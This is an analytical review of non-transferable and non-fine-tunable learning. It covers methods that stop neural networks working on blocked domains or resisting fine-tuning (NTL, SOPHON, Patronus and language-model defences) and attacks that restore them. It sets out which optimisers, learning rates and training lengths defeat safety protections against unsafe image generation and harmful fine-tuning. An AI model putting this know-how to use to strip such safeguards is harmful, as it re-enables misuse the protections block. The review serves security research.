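# Attacks that restore the performance of non-transferable and locked models

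## What blocked and locked models are, and what counts as restoring them

Blocked and locked models are neural networks designed to fail under certain conditions. A blocked model works on one kind of data and gives useless answers on another. A locked model performs normally only when its user supplies a secret: a key, a patch on the input image, a "passport" (secret values that feed into the network's layers) or a password. Developers build such models to protect an expensive product against copying and unlicensed use, or to prevent a public model from being used for harmful tasks. Restoring the model's accuracy without permission defeats this protection. The first method for training a network to fail on chosen data appeared in 2021, and researchers have since tested how easily an outsider can restore the missing accuracy.

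### Domains, and why an owner would block one

In machine learning, a domain is a set of data with a common origin and look. Two domains can show the same objects but differ in resolution, lighting, background or style. The usual example in this field is a pair of photograph collections, CIFAR-10 and STL-10. CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton describe in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, divided equally among ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. STL-10, from Stanford, is based on CIFAR-10's design, but its images are 96 by 96 pixels and it has far fewer labelled examples per class.

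CIFAR-10 and STL-10 share only nine of their ten classes, because CIFAR-10 has frogs where STL-10 has monkeys. *Self-ensembling for visual domain adaptation* (French, Mackiewicz and Fisher, 2017) dropped both and used the remaining nine. *Non-Transferable Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), which introduced NTL, did the same, although papers in the field still refer to ten classes.

An ordinary classifier trained on one collection works fairly well on the other. French and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 alone, and these labelled 73–75% of STL-10 images correctly. Networks trained on STL-10 labelled 52–59% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Non-transferable learning (NTL) removes this transfer by training a model to stay accurate on the authorised domain, where it should work, and lose its accuracy on the blocked domain, where it should fail. Papers often call the authorised domain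 the source domain and the blocked domain the target or unauthorised domain.

One reason owners want to restrict a model to certain data is licensing. Earlier protections encrypted a network's parameters with a secret key, but Wang and colleagues point out that a customer with the key, or anyone who obtained a leaked one, could then run the model on any data. A model that works only on the licensed kind of data would prevent such unrestricted use. They give the example of a company that trains a recommendation system on adults and wants to prevent its use on teenagers.

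Blocking can also prove ownership. The owner stamps a faint pattern on copies of the training images and uses the stamped copies as the blocked domain. An ordinary model scores about the same with and without the stamp, but the accuracy of the owner's model, or a stolen copy of it, drops sharply on stamped images.

Misuse is also a concern. *SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) raises the concern that people could adapt a public model to infer sexual orientation or generate sexually explicit pictures. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, a survey of the field by Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025), extends the idea to language models, with harmless requests as the authorised domain and harmful ones as the blocked domain.

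### How training produces the failure

For each image a classifier computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits. A standard function, softmax, converts them into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest probability is the answer. Training then needs a loss, a number for how wrong the probabilities are. Many blocking methods use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a distribution q lies from a reference distribution p:

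KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

A true label puts all its probability on one class, so the sum reduces to −log q for that class. The loss is about 0.1 if the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 if it gives 0.1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

Entropy, −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ, is a related quantity that an attacker can use without labels. It measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the classes, and with ten classes it ranges from zero, when one class has all the probability, to about 2.3, when each has a tenth. *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising* (Xiang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) computes it on single predictions to measure confidence, and on whole batches to check whether the predictions cover all the classes or are concentrated in a few.

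Most blocking methods are variants of one objective, which both the survey and Hong, Shen and Liu (2024), in *Your Transferability Barrier is Fragile*, set out in the same form:

minimise over θ: (average loss on authorised data) − λ × (average loss on blocked data)

Here θ stands for the network's weights. The first term is the ordinary training loss, and lowering it makes the model accurate on the authorised domain. The second term has a minus sign, so training raises the loss on blocked data and pushes the model towards wrong answers there. The number λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. Setting λ = 0 gives an ordinary model, while a large λ strengthens the block but loses some accuracy on the authorised domain.

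In a hypothetical example where λ is 0.1, a network starts with a loss of 0.20 on authorised data and 0.90 on blocked data, for a total of 0.11. A change in the weights that raises the two losses to 0.25 and 2.30 lowers the total to 0.02. Training therefore favours the change, even though it makes the model slightly worse on authorised data. Because the blocked loss has no upper limit, it could dominate the total, so Wang and colleagues capped the second term. Other designers avoid the problem by training the model to give a fixed wrong answer or an even spread of probabilities on blocked data.

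The objective concerns only what the network outputs with its current weights on the data it is given. A network can meet this objective and still be able to recognise a horse in an STL-10 photograph. Attacks change either the weights or the images, and the objective doesn't cover either change.

Blocking comes in two settings. In target-specified NTL, the owner knows which domain to block and has samples of it, so the objective applies directly. Source-only NTL aims to block everything except the authorised domain. The owner cannot collect samples of everything, so the training procedure creates substitutes, either by distorting authorised images or by having a second network generate variations on them, and treats these as the blocked domain. How widely the block works depends on how well the substitutes represent unseen data. Ownership proofs normally use the target-specified setting,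 since the owner designs the stamp, while licensing calls for the source-only setting. Wang and colleagues combine source-only NTL with a patch. Authorised images that carry the patch form the authorised domain, and the same images without it join the substitutes in the blocked domain.

Neither setting accounts for fine-tuning, which means continuing to train an existing network on new data, usually much less than the original training took. Someone fine-tuning a model may update every weight or only the last layer, and may first reset that layer to random values. Non-fine-tunable learning is training meant to keep a model's accuracy on the blocked domain low even after someone fine-tunes it on that domain. Deng and colleagues set the standard that fine-tuning the protected model should cost at least as much as training a new one from scratch.

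### What an attacker might hold

The attacks someone can use depend on the form in which they have the model and the data available to them.

| Resource | What it allows | Who would realistically hold it |
|---|---|---|
| The weights (white-box access) | Fine-tuning or any other change to the network | Anyone, if the owner has published the model; a customer who runs it on their own machines; a thief |
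| Outputs only (black-box access) | Sending inputs and reading the logits, or only the winning class | Any customer of an online service |
| A few authorised samples, normally with labels | Fine-tuning where the model still works; learning what an acceptable input looks like | Licensed customers, and anyone who receives or steals data from them |
| Unlabelled blocked samples | Adapting the model to the blocked domain, or altering the samples to suit the model | Almost anyone who wants to use the model there, since these are the inputs they want classified |
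| Labelled blocked samples | Fine-tuning directly on the blocked task, or training a new model for it | Someone who can pay for labelling or finds a labelled public collection |

An attack combines one of the first two rows with one or more of the others. TransNTL (Hong, Shen and Liu, 2024) uses the weights and a few authorised images. JailNTL (Xiang and colleagues) needs only the model's outputs, along with a few authorised images and some unlabelled blocked ones. By default it uses the logits. If a service returns only the predicted class, an attacker can drop the part of the method that relies on confidence, and Xiang and colleagues report that the attack still performs well. "A few" can mean 1% of the authorised training set, which would be 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

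Xiang and colleagues assume that the attacker has authorised data, because most people who can query a private service are licensed users who already have such data. A licensed user may want to use the model beyond the licence, or may leak both the access and the data to somebody else. The assumption seems right for a licensing block, which is supposed to restrain the customer.

Assuming that an attacker has labelled blocked data is more contentious. Hong and colleagues call this a strong assumption in their survey and consider unlabelled samples more realistic. The assumption is easier to accept in the misuse cases that worry Deng and colleagues, because someone who wanted to build a classifier for a sensitive trait would have to gather labelled examples whichever model they started from.

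### Measuring what comes back

The basic measure is accuracy, the share of test images that a model labels correctly, calculated separately for each domain. Guessing at random among ten equally common classes gives 10%, the chance level. (With the nine classes that CIFAR-10 and STL-10 share, it would be 11%, a difference too small to affect any conclusion.) A model that gives every image the same label also scores 10% on such a test, so a chance-level score does not distinguish it from random guessing. A score far below chance would mean that the output still depends on the correct class, but in a way that favors wrong labels.

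Papers use "%" for both relative changes in accuracy and changes in percentage points. Wang and colleagues report relative drops. In one of their tests with handwritten digits, accuracy on the blocked domain fell from 97.0% to 11.7%, a drop of 85.3 percentage points, or 88% of the starting value. Xiang and colleagues use percentage points. Their reported increase of up to 55.7% is a rise from 9.0% to 64.7%, which is a relative increase of more than 600%. From here on, gains and losses are in percentage points.

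The survey's authors also fold the two accuracies into a single score, overall performance:

(authorised accuracy + (100 − blocked accuracy)) / 2

The overall score suits the comparison of defences, where high authorised accuracy and low blocked accuracy are both good, but it is a poor guide to attacks. Suppose one attack leaves a model with 80% accuracy on the authorised domain and 60% on the blocked one, while another damages the network so badly that it scores 10% on both. The overall scores are 60 and 50, and the lower score makes the second attack look more serious even though it restored nothing. An evaluation of attacks therefore has to put blocked accuracy first and report authorised accuracy beside it to show the damage. Attackers who care only about the blocked domain will not mind that damage.

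A gain in points still leaves open how complete the restoration is. Full restoration does not mean 100%, since an ordinary model also makes mistakes on a domain it never trained on. The natural ceiling is the ordinary model itself, the same network trained normally on the authorised domain. The gap closed is the share of the lost accuracy that an attack brings back:

gap closed = (after attack − before attack) / (ordinary model − before attack)

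Suppose an ordinary model scores 70% on the blocked domain, a blocked version scores 10%, and an attack raises the blocked version's score to 55%. The attack has recovered 45 of the 60 lost points, so it has closed 75% of the gap. If the ordinary model had scored 90%, the same 45 points would have closed only 56% of the gap.

The figure can exceed 100% because an attacker who fine-tunes on labelled images from the blocked domain supplies information that the ordinary model never had. The excess measures new learning rather than restoration. The figure is also unreliable when blocking removed little accuracy. On TerraInc, a set of wildlife photographs from different camera sites, Hong and colleagues measured 14.9% accuracy for the ordinary model on the blocked domain and 8.8% after the original NTL method. With a gap of about six points, a random variation of two points would look like a third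 of a full restoration.

### Two baselines for a practical threat

An attack that aims at a working model is a practical threat only if it produces a better model than the attacker could get by other means. The two obvious alternatives are training a network from scratch on whatever data they hold and using or fine-tuning a freely available model. An attack that recovers most of the lost performance is still a waste of the attacker's time if either alternative works at least as well.

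Deng and colleagues include a comparison with training from scratch in their definition of a successful attack. In their experiment, they blocked CIFAR-10 in a network pre-trained on ten easily recognised classes from the larger ImageNet collection. A network that started from random weights reached 62.7% on CIFAR-10 after 20 passes through the training data. The unprotected version of the pre-trained network reached about 85% when they fine-tuned all its weights for the same time, which is a fair stand-in for what a free model would offer. They would therefore count an attack that lifted the protected network to 70% as a partial success, although it would be pointless for anyone able to download a comparable network without the protection.

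The from-scratch figure depends heavily on data and effort. The networks of French and colleagues, trained on CIFAR-10 for 300 passes and tested on nine classes, reached 89–90%, far above 62.7%. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021) even reports that small models trained from scratch on very large datasets outperformed fine-tuned ones, though it did not check whether better tuning would have let the fine-tuned models catch up. A fair test therefore gives every route the same data and computing time.

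The French figures also show that the value of restoring a model depends on which domain is blocked. Suppose CIFAR-10 is the authorised domain and STL-10 the blocked one. An ordinary CIFAR-10 model scores up to 75% on STL-10, whereas a network trained on STL-10's own small labelled set scores 68–71%. If blocking had cut the score to 10%, an attack would have to recover about nine-tenths of the loss to match a network trained from scratch on those labels. If the domains are swapped, even a perfectly restored model does worse than one trained from scratch. An ordinary STL-10 model scores at most 59% on CIFAR-10, about 30 points less than a network trained on CIFAR-10 directly.

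Someone with only unlabelled images cannot train a classifier from scratch in the usual way, so a much weaker restoration may be useful to them if no free model does the job. The baselines do not apply to ownership proofs. A thief already has a model that works on normal images, and the only reason to restore its accuracy on stamped images is to erase the owner's evidence.

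## What the designers of blocking methods found when they tested them

Wang and colleagues took their robustness tests for NTL from research on watermarks, which here are hidden behaviours that let an owner recognise a stolen network. A thief will try to erase the watermark without harming the network's normal performance. The tests therefore used stamped copies of the authorised images as the blocked domain, as in an ownership proof, rather than a separate dataset such as STL-10. The stamp added red to every pixel in an even row or an even column.

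### Treating the block as a watermark

Wang and colleagues tried six attacks. The first four fine-tuned the network for 200 epochs (passes through the data) on 30% of the authorised training images, or about 2,400 images. The first updated every weight. The second also updated every weight, but only after resetting the final layers, which turn the network's internal features into class scores, to random values. The third scaled the learning rate by an estimate of how much each weight matters. The fourth added unlabelled images from similar domains and used the network's own answers as labels. The fifth attack wrote a new watermark over the old one, and the sixth set 70% of the weights to zero.

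None of the six attacks worked. An ordinary CIFAR-10 model labelled 81.7% of stamped images correctly, and the blocked model labelled 14.8% correctly. After the attacks, the blocked model scored between 12.9% and 15.0%. Across all eight image collections in the test, the largest rise was three points, from 12.1% to 15.1%. Deleting weights did the most damage, but to accuracy on unstamped images, which fell by roughly 10 to 32 points.

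*Model Barrier*, by a different group (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), proposed a refinement called CUTI-domain. It treats the mean and variance of a network's internal features as an image's "style" and the rest as its content. During training, it builds an artificial domain that combines the content of blocked images with the style of authorised ones. The network learns to fail on this artificial domain and on the real blocked domain in alternate epochs, which should tighten the boundary around the authorised domain. The designers also embedded a watermark and report that it withstood common removal methods.

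### Why authorised data makes a weak test

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights in proportion to its error on the training images. For the usual classification loss, the gradient at each logit is the predicted probability minus the true one. Suppose a blocked model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on an authorised image and 0.01 on a blocked image. The gradient at the correct logit is then −0.01 for the authorised image and −0.99 for the blocked one, about a hundred times larger in magnitude. An attacker who fine-tunes only on authorised images gets only the small gradient, so there is almost no error to correct, and the loss does not include performance on blocked images.

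The block could still disappear as a side effect. Ordinary watermarks often do, because the network has memorised some odd examples and forgets them as its weights change. Wang and colleagues attribute NTL's survival to its wrong answers depending on features that all blocked images share, which overlap little with the features used for the main task. The attack that reset the final layers gives this some support. Random layers make large errors at first, so the attack had something to correct, yet accuracy on stamped CIFAR-10 images stayed at 14.9%, apparently because the block is in the earlier layers as well. But the attack never trained the new final layers on stamped images with correct labels, so the test doesn't show whether the earlier layers still separate stamped cats from stamped ships.

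NTL's designers anticipated this weakness, warning that if training altered only the final layers, an attacker could easily restore accuracy with a small number of labelled images from the blocked domain. To prevent this, they multiplied the loss on that domain by a measure of the distance between the model's internal features for the two domains, so that training would also push the features apart. They did not test the attack on the resulting model. They also believed that adaptation methods using only unlabelled images would fail against NTL, but did not test this either.

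The watermark tests are reasonable for proving ownership, since a thief may well have clean images and not know about the stamp. (A thief who discovered the stamp could easily add it to labelled images and fine-tune on those.) For licensing or preventing misuse, the tests omit the obvious attacker, who has data from the blocked domain. They also understate what an attacker can do with authorised images, since TransNTL later used distorted copies of them to restore accuracy. Most designers of blocking methods ignored fine-tuning on blocked data, as Hong and colleagues point out, until SOPHON posed the problem formally in 2024.

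### Giving the attacker labelled blocked images

Deng and colleagues first trained CAFormer, an image classifier with about 54 million weights, on ImageNette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes. They then blocked CIFAR-10, splitting its training set equally between the defender and the attacker. The attacker fine-tuned for 20 epochs by updating all weights, updating all weights after resetting the last layer, or updating only the last layer after resetting it.

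ImageNette's classes, which include churches and golf balls, do not match CIFAR-10's, so even the ordinary model scored 9.3% on CIFAR-10 before fine-tuning. Blocking had no existing accuracy to remove, so the gap closed is not a meaningful measure here. The defence has to protect the head start that a pre-trained network gives someone learning a new task, so the right comparison is with an ordinary model after the same fine-tuning.

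| Starting point | ImageNette accuracy before the attack | CIFAR-10 before | After 20 epochs, all weights | After 20 epochs, last layer reset, all weights | After 20 epochs, reset last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | – | – | 62.7% | – | – |
| Ordinary model | 99.6% | 9.3% | 84.8% | 85.1% | 44.5% |
| Original NTL method | 90.2% | 10.3% | 84.4% | 86.7% | 56.2% |
| SOPHON | 96.2% | 10.0% | 15.2% | 13.3% | 10.4% |

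NTL delayed the attacker only briefly. After one epoch of updating all weights, the NTL model was at 11.7% and the ordinary model at 42.8%, but the NTL model reached 72.5% by the fifth epoch, and by the twentieth there was practically no difference between the two. When the attacker retrained only the last layer, the NTL model beat the ordinary one by almost 12 points. This is probably because NTL training uses labelled images from the blocked domain, so the network learns features that distinguish them while learning to get them wrong.

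### How SOPHON rehearses the attack

SOPHON tries to find weights from which fine-tuning goes badly. It borrows from meta-learning, a family of methods that train a network to be a good starting point for later learning, and reverses the aim. Three settings define a fine-tuning attack in this scheme. The learning rate sets the size of each change to the weights, the batch size is the number of images behind each change, and the optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes. Each round of training then runs as follows:

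1. The procedure copies the current network and draws an attack at random. The learning rate is 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻³ or 10⁻², and the batch size is 50, 100, 150, 200 or 250. The copy either keeps its last layer or starts with a random one.
2. It fine-tunes all the copy's weights on blocked images for 50 updates, always with Adam, a popular optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.
3. After every update it measures how well the copy does on other blocked images, and it adds up the 50 results.
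4. It changes the weights of the real network in the direction that should make this total worse for the attacker, and discards the copy.
5. It trains the real network on a batch of authorised images, to keep its normal accuracy.

Deng and colleagues ran 800 rounds on three processors, each of which simulated one attack per round. An exact version of step 4 would trace how each starting weight affects the outcome 50 updates later, which takes a great deal of computation. They instead computed the direction at the copy's final weights and applied it to the real network, a shortcut they acknowledge may make the method less accurate.

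In their trials, training often diverged when step 4 raised the usual loss, because the gradient of that loss grows as the predictions get worse. They replaced it with two alternatives whose gradients shrink as the defence succeeds. The first, −log(1 − q), where q is the probability of the correct class, pushes that probability towards zero. It needs labels and blocks only the labelled task, so a defender could prevent a face model from learning to classify race while leaving other uses of face images intact. The second pushes the output towards equal probabilities for all classes. It needs no labels and suppresses every classification task on those images.

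The simulation defines what the network has trained against: 25 combinations of learning rate and batch size, a single optimiser and 50 updates. A real attacker can go on much longer. Twenty epochs in the main experiment came to 5,000 updates, a hundred times the length of the rehearsal. (At the stated batch size of 200, that count implies 50,000 images per epoch, although half of CIFAR-10's training set is 25,000.)

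### Where SOPHON gave way

The low scores in the table come from one default attack, which used the Momentum optimiser and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. Under similar conditions, SOPHON also kept accuracy low on four other blocked datasets, at between 8.8% and 19.6% after 20 epochs. The highest figure, on photographs of house numbers, was the same in every run and equals the share of the digit 1 in the test set, so the network was probably labelling every image as a 1. Across five network designs, the highest accuracy was 18.0%.

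Changing the optimiser made far more difference. Accuracy was still rising after 20 epochs with three of the optimisers, so Deng and colleagues continued training with those for another 30.

| Attacker's optimiser | From scratch, 20 epochs | Ordinary model, 20 epochs | SOPHON, 20 epochs | SOPHON, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 62.2% | 85.0% | 10.6% | – |
| Nesterov | 62.6% | 84.9% | 10.4% | – |
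| Adagrad | 64.2% | 84.6% | 22.2% | 49.8% |
| Adadelta | 64.4% | 87.3% | 56.4% | 78.8% |
| Adam | 63.5% | 89.9% | 50.2% | 75.6% |

SOPHON simulates fine-tuning with Adam when it trains the protected network, but fine-tuning with Adam still overcame the protection. The network's accuracy was 10.0% after ten epochs, so the protection would have looked perfect if the test had stopped there. Deng and colleagues reply that the attacker ends up only 10 to 13 points above training from scratch and needs about ten times as many epochs to get there. The conference reviewers noted in their published summary that this is a partial success for the attacker by Deng and colleagues' own definition.

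The averages understate the risk, because an attacker can repeat the attack and keep the best run. With Adagrad, the standard deviation over five runs was 32 points, so the attack must have worked in some runs and failed in others. Momentum with a learning rate of 10⁻² averaged 39.2%, with a standard deviation of 35 points, which is close to the ordinary model's 41.9% at the same setting.

At the lowest learning rates, the protected network scored about 1% after fine-tuning. This is so far below chance that the network must still have been distinguishing between the classes.

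### Non-Transferable Pruning and the question of sample size

Deng and colleagues fixed the amount of data available to the attacker. Ding, Su and colleagues (2024) argue in *Non-transferable Pruning* that testing at any single sample size can mislead. With plenty of labelled images, training from scratch does as well as fine-tuning, so a pre-trained network looks useless to the attacker even if it would have greatly helped someone with a hundred images. A test with very few images cannot show what an attacker with more data would achieve.

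Their measure, the area under the sample-wise learning curve (SLC-AUC), covers a range of sizes. The tester fine-tunes the protected network on subsets of the blocked training data, trains a fresh network on the same subsets, and plots both test accuracies against the number of images n on a logarithmic scale. The score is the area between the curves:

SLC-AUC = ∫ (fine-tuned accuracy − from-scratch accuracy) d(log n)

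A positive score means that, overall, the attacker does better by fine-tuning the protected network than by training a new one from scratch, and a negative score means the opposite. Suppose fine-tuning gives 60%, 75% and 85% accuracy with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 images, and training from scratch gives 30%, 65% and 88%. At 10,000 images the block seems to work, because fine-tuning is three points worse than training from scratch. But the score over the whole range is about +0.24 (with straight lines between the points and base-10 logarithms), and with 100 images fine-tuning doubles the attacker's accuracy. The size of the score depends on the range of n and the base of the logarithm, so scores can be compared within an experiment but not easily between papers.

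Ding and colleagues reason that a network can have a high loss on blocked data either because it mixes the classes up internally or because it separates them well but attaches the wrong labels. Fine-tuning quickly repairs wrong labels, so they add a term to the training objective that pulls the classes of the blocked domain together in the network's internal features while spreading out the images within each class. The defence alternates between training on this objective and setting weights to zero, until up to 99% of the weights are removed.

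They tested it on 20 pairs drawn from five digit datasets, with full fine-tuning for 30 epochs, and ran the two earlier methods for comparison.

| Method | Mean SLC-AUC over the 20 pairs | Range | Pairs where the protected network helped the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original NTL method | 1.04 | 0.16 to 1.64 | 20 |
| CUTI-domain | 1.27 | 0.68 to 2.12 | 20 |
| Non-Transferable Pruning | −0.40 | −1.56 to 0.51 | 4 |

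Pruning failed most clearly, at 0.50 and 0.51, with photographs of house numbers and synthetic coloured digits, whichever of the two was authorised. The two collections look alike, and Ding and colleagues concede that it is hard to keep knowledge of one from carrying over to the other. Blocking is therefore weakest where the domains are similar, which is also where an attacker has most to gain from the model. Pruning also left more accuracy on harder tasks. With ImageNette authorised and a set of dog breeds blocked, the pruned network reached 43.7% on the dogs, and with the roles reversed it reached 68.7% on ImageNette, against a chance level of 10%.

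A smaller experiment shows how much the learning rate can affect an attack's success. The attacker had 10% of a set of scanned postal digits and updated all weights. Against CUTI-domain, this gave 56% accuracy at a learning rate of 10⁻³ and 96% at 10⁻⁵, so a test at only the higher rate would have made the method look moderately robust. The pruned network stayed at or below 32% at all three rates tested.

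### Image generators and language models

Four of SOPHON's seven designers extended its approach to image generators in *PATRONUS* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025), which modifies Stable Diffusion 1.4 to prevent it from producing sexual images. Patronus retrains the decoder, which turns the generator's internal result into a visible picture, to return a blank image when that result is unsafe. This builds the filter into the weights, because an external filter is easy to delete from the code. Patronus then hardens both the decoder and the main image-forming network by training them against simulated attacks. Each attack runs for 20 updates with one of two optimisers, one of four learning rates from 5×10⁻⁵ to 10⁻², and batches of 4 to 30 images.

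Li and colleagues tested their defence, Patronus, by fine-tuning the protected generator on 200 unsafe images with captions and scoring how well its pictures matched unsafe prompts. A black image scores about 15 or 16. Generators protected by two earlier defences reached 32.5 after one update and 34.2 within ten, while the one protected by Patronus stayed near 17.5. They also tested attackers who had already defeated half of the defence. When only the main network remained protected and the attacker had 3,000 unsafe images, two of the five optimisers brought its error down to slightly above that of the unprotected network.

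In its designers' tests, Patronus withstood attackers with fewer than 2,000 images and 500 updates, but it began to fail against those with more, occasionally producing unsafe pictures. They estimate that an attacker needs 10 times the data and 25 times the computation that earlier defences required. That is a real increase, but from a very low base, since 500 updates is a tenth of what the attackers of SOPHON made in 20 epochs. The protection also matters only if the generator's owner has never released an unprotected version, because anyone who wants unsafe pictures can otherwise download that version, as they can with Stable Diffusion 1.4.

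Similar methods exist for language models. In *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) try to hinder unauthorised fine-tuning on any task. They choose 70% of the weights early on, train only those and leave the rest at their random starting values. The owner releases the model but keeps the list of trained weights secret. An outsider who fine-tunes all the weights also changes the untrained ones, which should make learning unstable.

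In the designers' tests on a model with about 1.1 billion weights, protection reduced the gain from fine-tuning but did not prevent it. When the task was to judge whether film reviews were positive, full fine-tuning raised an ordinary model's accuracy from 50.7% to 83.1% and the protected model's from 50.8% to 76.0%, so the attacker still got over three-quarters of the usual gain. When the task was to match questions to answers, the protected model rose from 50.7% to 63.8%, while the ordinary one reached 79.4%, so the attacker got less than half the usual gain.

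Other designs of 2026 aim at harmful behaviour in particular, and their self-tests vary widely:

- PATCHER, the defence in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), rehearses stronger attacks than its predecessors. Its designers report that it remains vulnerable at certain learning rates and with certain optimisers. Attack success rose as the learning rate went from 10⁻⁵ to 5×10⁻⁵ and fell again at 10⁻⁴, so testing only the two ends would have missed the worst case.
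- The defence in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) had a small advantage left after harmless fine-tuning followed by ten epochs of attack. The protected model scored 5.1% on the measure of forbidden capability and the undefended one 6.5%.
- *Gradient Immunity* (2026) has the cleanest result. Harmful fine-tuning did not raise attack success in any of six settings, under a threshold strict enough to catch every example in a harmful reference set. In the hardest settings that strictness also made the model noticeably more conservative.

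### What a self-test can establish

A defender's test is most informative when the attack succeeds. Deng and colleagues had no reason to exaggerate the 75.6% that an attack with Adam recovered from their own method, and one successful attack is enough to refute a claim of general protection. A failed attack shows only that the method resisted one combination of optimiser, learning rate, amount of data and training length.

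The length of training used in a test deserves particular suspicion, because an attacker can choose a different length once the model is public. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) applied six defences against malicious fine-tuning to four language models and continued the same attack for longer. Harmfulness rose in all 72 runs on defended models. For Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate tested, the final harmfulness scores with and without a defence differed by at most 0.013. The paper concludes that in most cases current defences delay malicious fine-tuning rather than prevent it.

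The researchers who choose the attacks also want the defence to hold, which creates an incentive problem even when they are honest. Once an attack fails, they can finish the paper, and tuning the learning rate for another week could only spoil the result. SOPHON's main table, for instance, reports results for Momentum, one of the two optimisers against which the defence did best, while the figures for Adam and Adadelta appear later as a robustness check. The attacks in these papers are also mostly standard fine-tuning under different settings, whereas a determined opponent would study the defence and design an attack around it. Hong and colleagues later tested SOPHON independently in NTLBench, the benchmark they published with their survey.

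Designers who test a rival's method have an incentive to make the attack strong, because a strong attack makes their own method look better. They also have little reason to spend time tuning the older defence. Even so, the finding that NTL does not survive fine-tuning on labelled blocked data is fairly reliable, because Deng and colleagues and Ding and colleagues reached it separately, with different networks and data. The evidence against CUTI-domain is weaker, because among the designers' tests it comes only from Ding and colleagues' reproduction.

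## Diagnostic studies of how a blocked model fails

The designers tested whether a block survived an attack, but not how a blocked network fails. In 2024, before they built TransNTL, Hong and colleagues studied this by giving blocked models images from neither domain and comparing the outputs with those of an ordinary model. Later attacks exploit the weaknesses they found.

### Noise on authorised images

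A network trained with target-specified NTL should treat images from outside the blocked domain as an ordinary model would. Hong and colleagues tested this with Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel by a random amount. The standard deviation sets the typical size of the shifts, so raising it gradually moves images further from the authorised domain.

One experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with MNIST-M (the same digits on coloured backgrounds) as the blocked domain. Another used CIFAR-10, with STL-10 as the blocked domain.

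| Authorised images | Noise (standard deviation) | Ordinary model | Original NTL method | CUTI-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 98.6% |
| MNIST | 0.5 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 9.1% |
| MNIST | 1.0 | 72.1% | 29.9% | 9.1% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 33.4% | 14.6% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 100.0% | 56.0% | 65.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 97.4% | 9.6% | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 79.5% | 9.6% | 9.8% |
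| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 56.6% | 9.6% | 9.8% |

Adding noise of 0.1 to CIFAR-10 images hardly affects the ordinary model but makes both blocked models perform as badly as they do on STL-10, although they were not trained to fail on noisy CIFAR-10 images. The noisy images were probably made from training images, since the ordinary model labels 100% of them correctly at the lowest noise level but only 86.6% of unseen CIFAR-10 images. If so, the blocked models fail even on noisy copies of images they had learned to label correctly.

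Other changes to the images had a similar effect. After ten randomly chosen distortions from a standard set, the ordinary model labelled 70.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, the NTL model 34.9% and the CUTI-domain model 43.0%. The blocked models trained on MNIST also did worse than the ordinary one on photographs of house numbers, which the owner had not chosen to block. They scored 12.3% and 10.0%, against 37.9% for the ordinary model. A customer with a grainy camera might therefore get useless answers from a model they are licensed to use.

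### One answer, given with high confidence

To measure confidence, Hong and colleagues used MaxLogit, the largest logit fₖ(x) over all classes k for an image x:

MaxLogit(x) = maxₖ fₖ(x)

Probabilities would hide most of the differences among very confident answers. If one of ten classes has a logit of 10 and the others have 0, softmax gives that class a probability of 99.96%. Raising the logit to 1,000 adds only 0.04 percentage points to the probability but multiplies MaxLogit by 100.

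As the noise increased, the ordinary model's average MaxLogit fell, while that of both blocked models rose. The blocked models also gave high scores to images from the blocked domain. The ordinary model's scores are plotted on an axis that ends at 100, while the axis for CUTI-domain runs to 10,000. Comparisons between networks need some caution, because adding the same number to every logit raises MaxLogit without changing any probability. CUTI-domain networks with batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales internal features, had much lower scores but were still overconfident on noisy and blocked images.

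The blocked models also gave almost every blocked image the same label, while the ordinary model spread its predictions across the classes. Noisy authorised images tended to get that label too. This probably explains why some figures in the table stay at 9.1% or 9.6% at every noise level, since each is the share of one class among the test images.

The training objective does not require a single label for all blocked images. But a network only has to tell the domains apart to give every blocked image the same label, whereas to be wrong every time it would have to recognise each class and avoid it. The collapse to one label therefore suggests that training has produced a domain detector linked to a fixed answer. The noise results suggest that this detector reacts to almost anything that differs from clean authorised images, rather than to the blocked domain in particular. JailNTL later used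 confidence and the spread of predicted classes to guide its changes to blocked images.

### The loss-landscape account

Hong and colleagues use loss landscapes, which show how a network's loss changes with its weights, to explain why the failure spreads. Training brings the weights to a low point, or minimum. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, and sharp if they raise it steeply. Earlier research had linked flat minima to better performance on unfamiliar domains.

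Hong and colleagues treat NTL training as two tasks, classifying authorised images and failing on blocked ones. In their plots, the loss minimum is extremely sharp for the authorised domain and relatively flat for the blocked one. They conclude that the failure generalises further than the ability to classify, so the model usually fails on images from outside both domains.

The main plots show two models, one for each blocking method, on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. Plots for three other pairs of domains have the same shape, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. But the plots do not establish a cause. They include no ordinary model, so they do not show how much of the sharpness comes from blocking. The flatness could also result from the overconfidence, because if one class's score leads by hundreds of points, small changes to the weights will not change the prediction. Sharpness also depends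 on how the weights are scaled. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves every output unchanged but alters the landscape.

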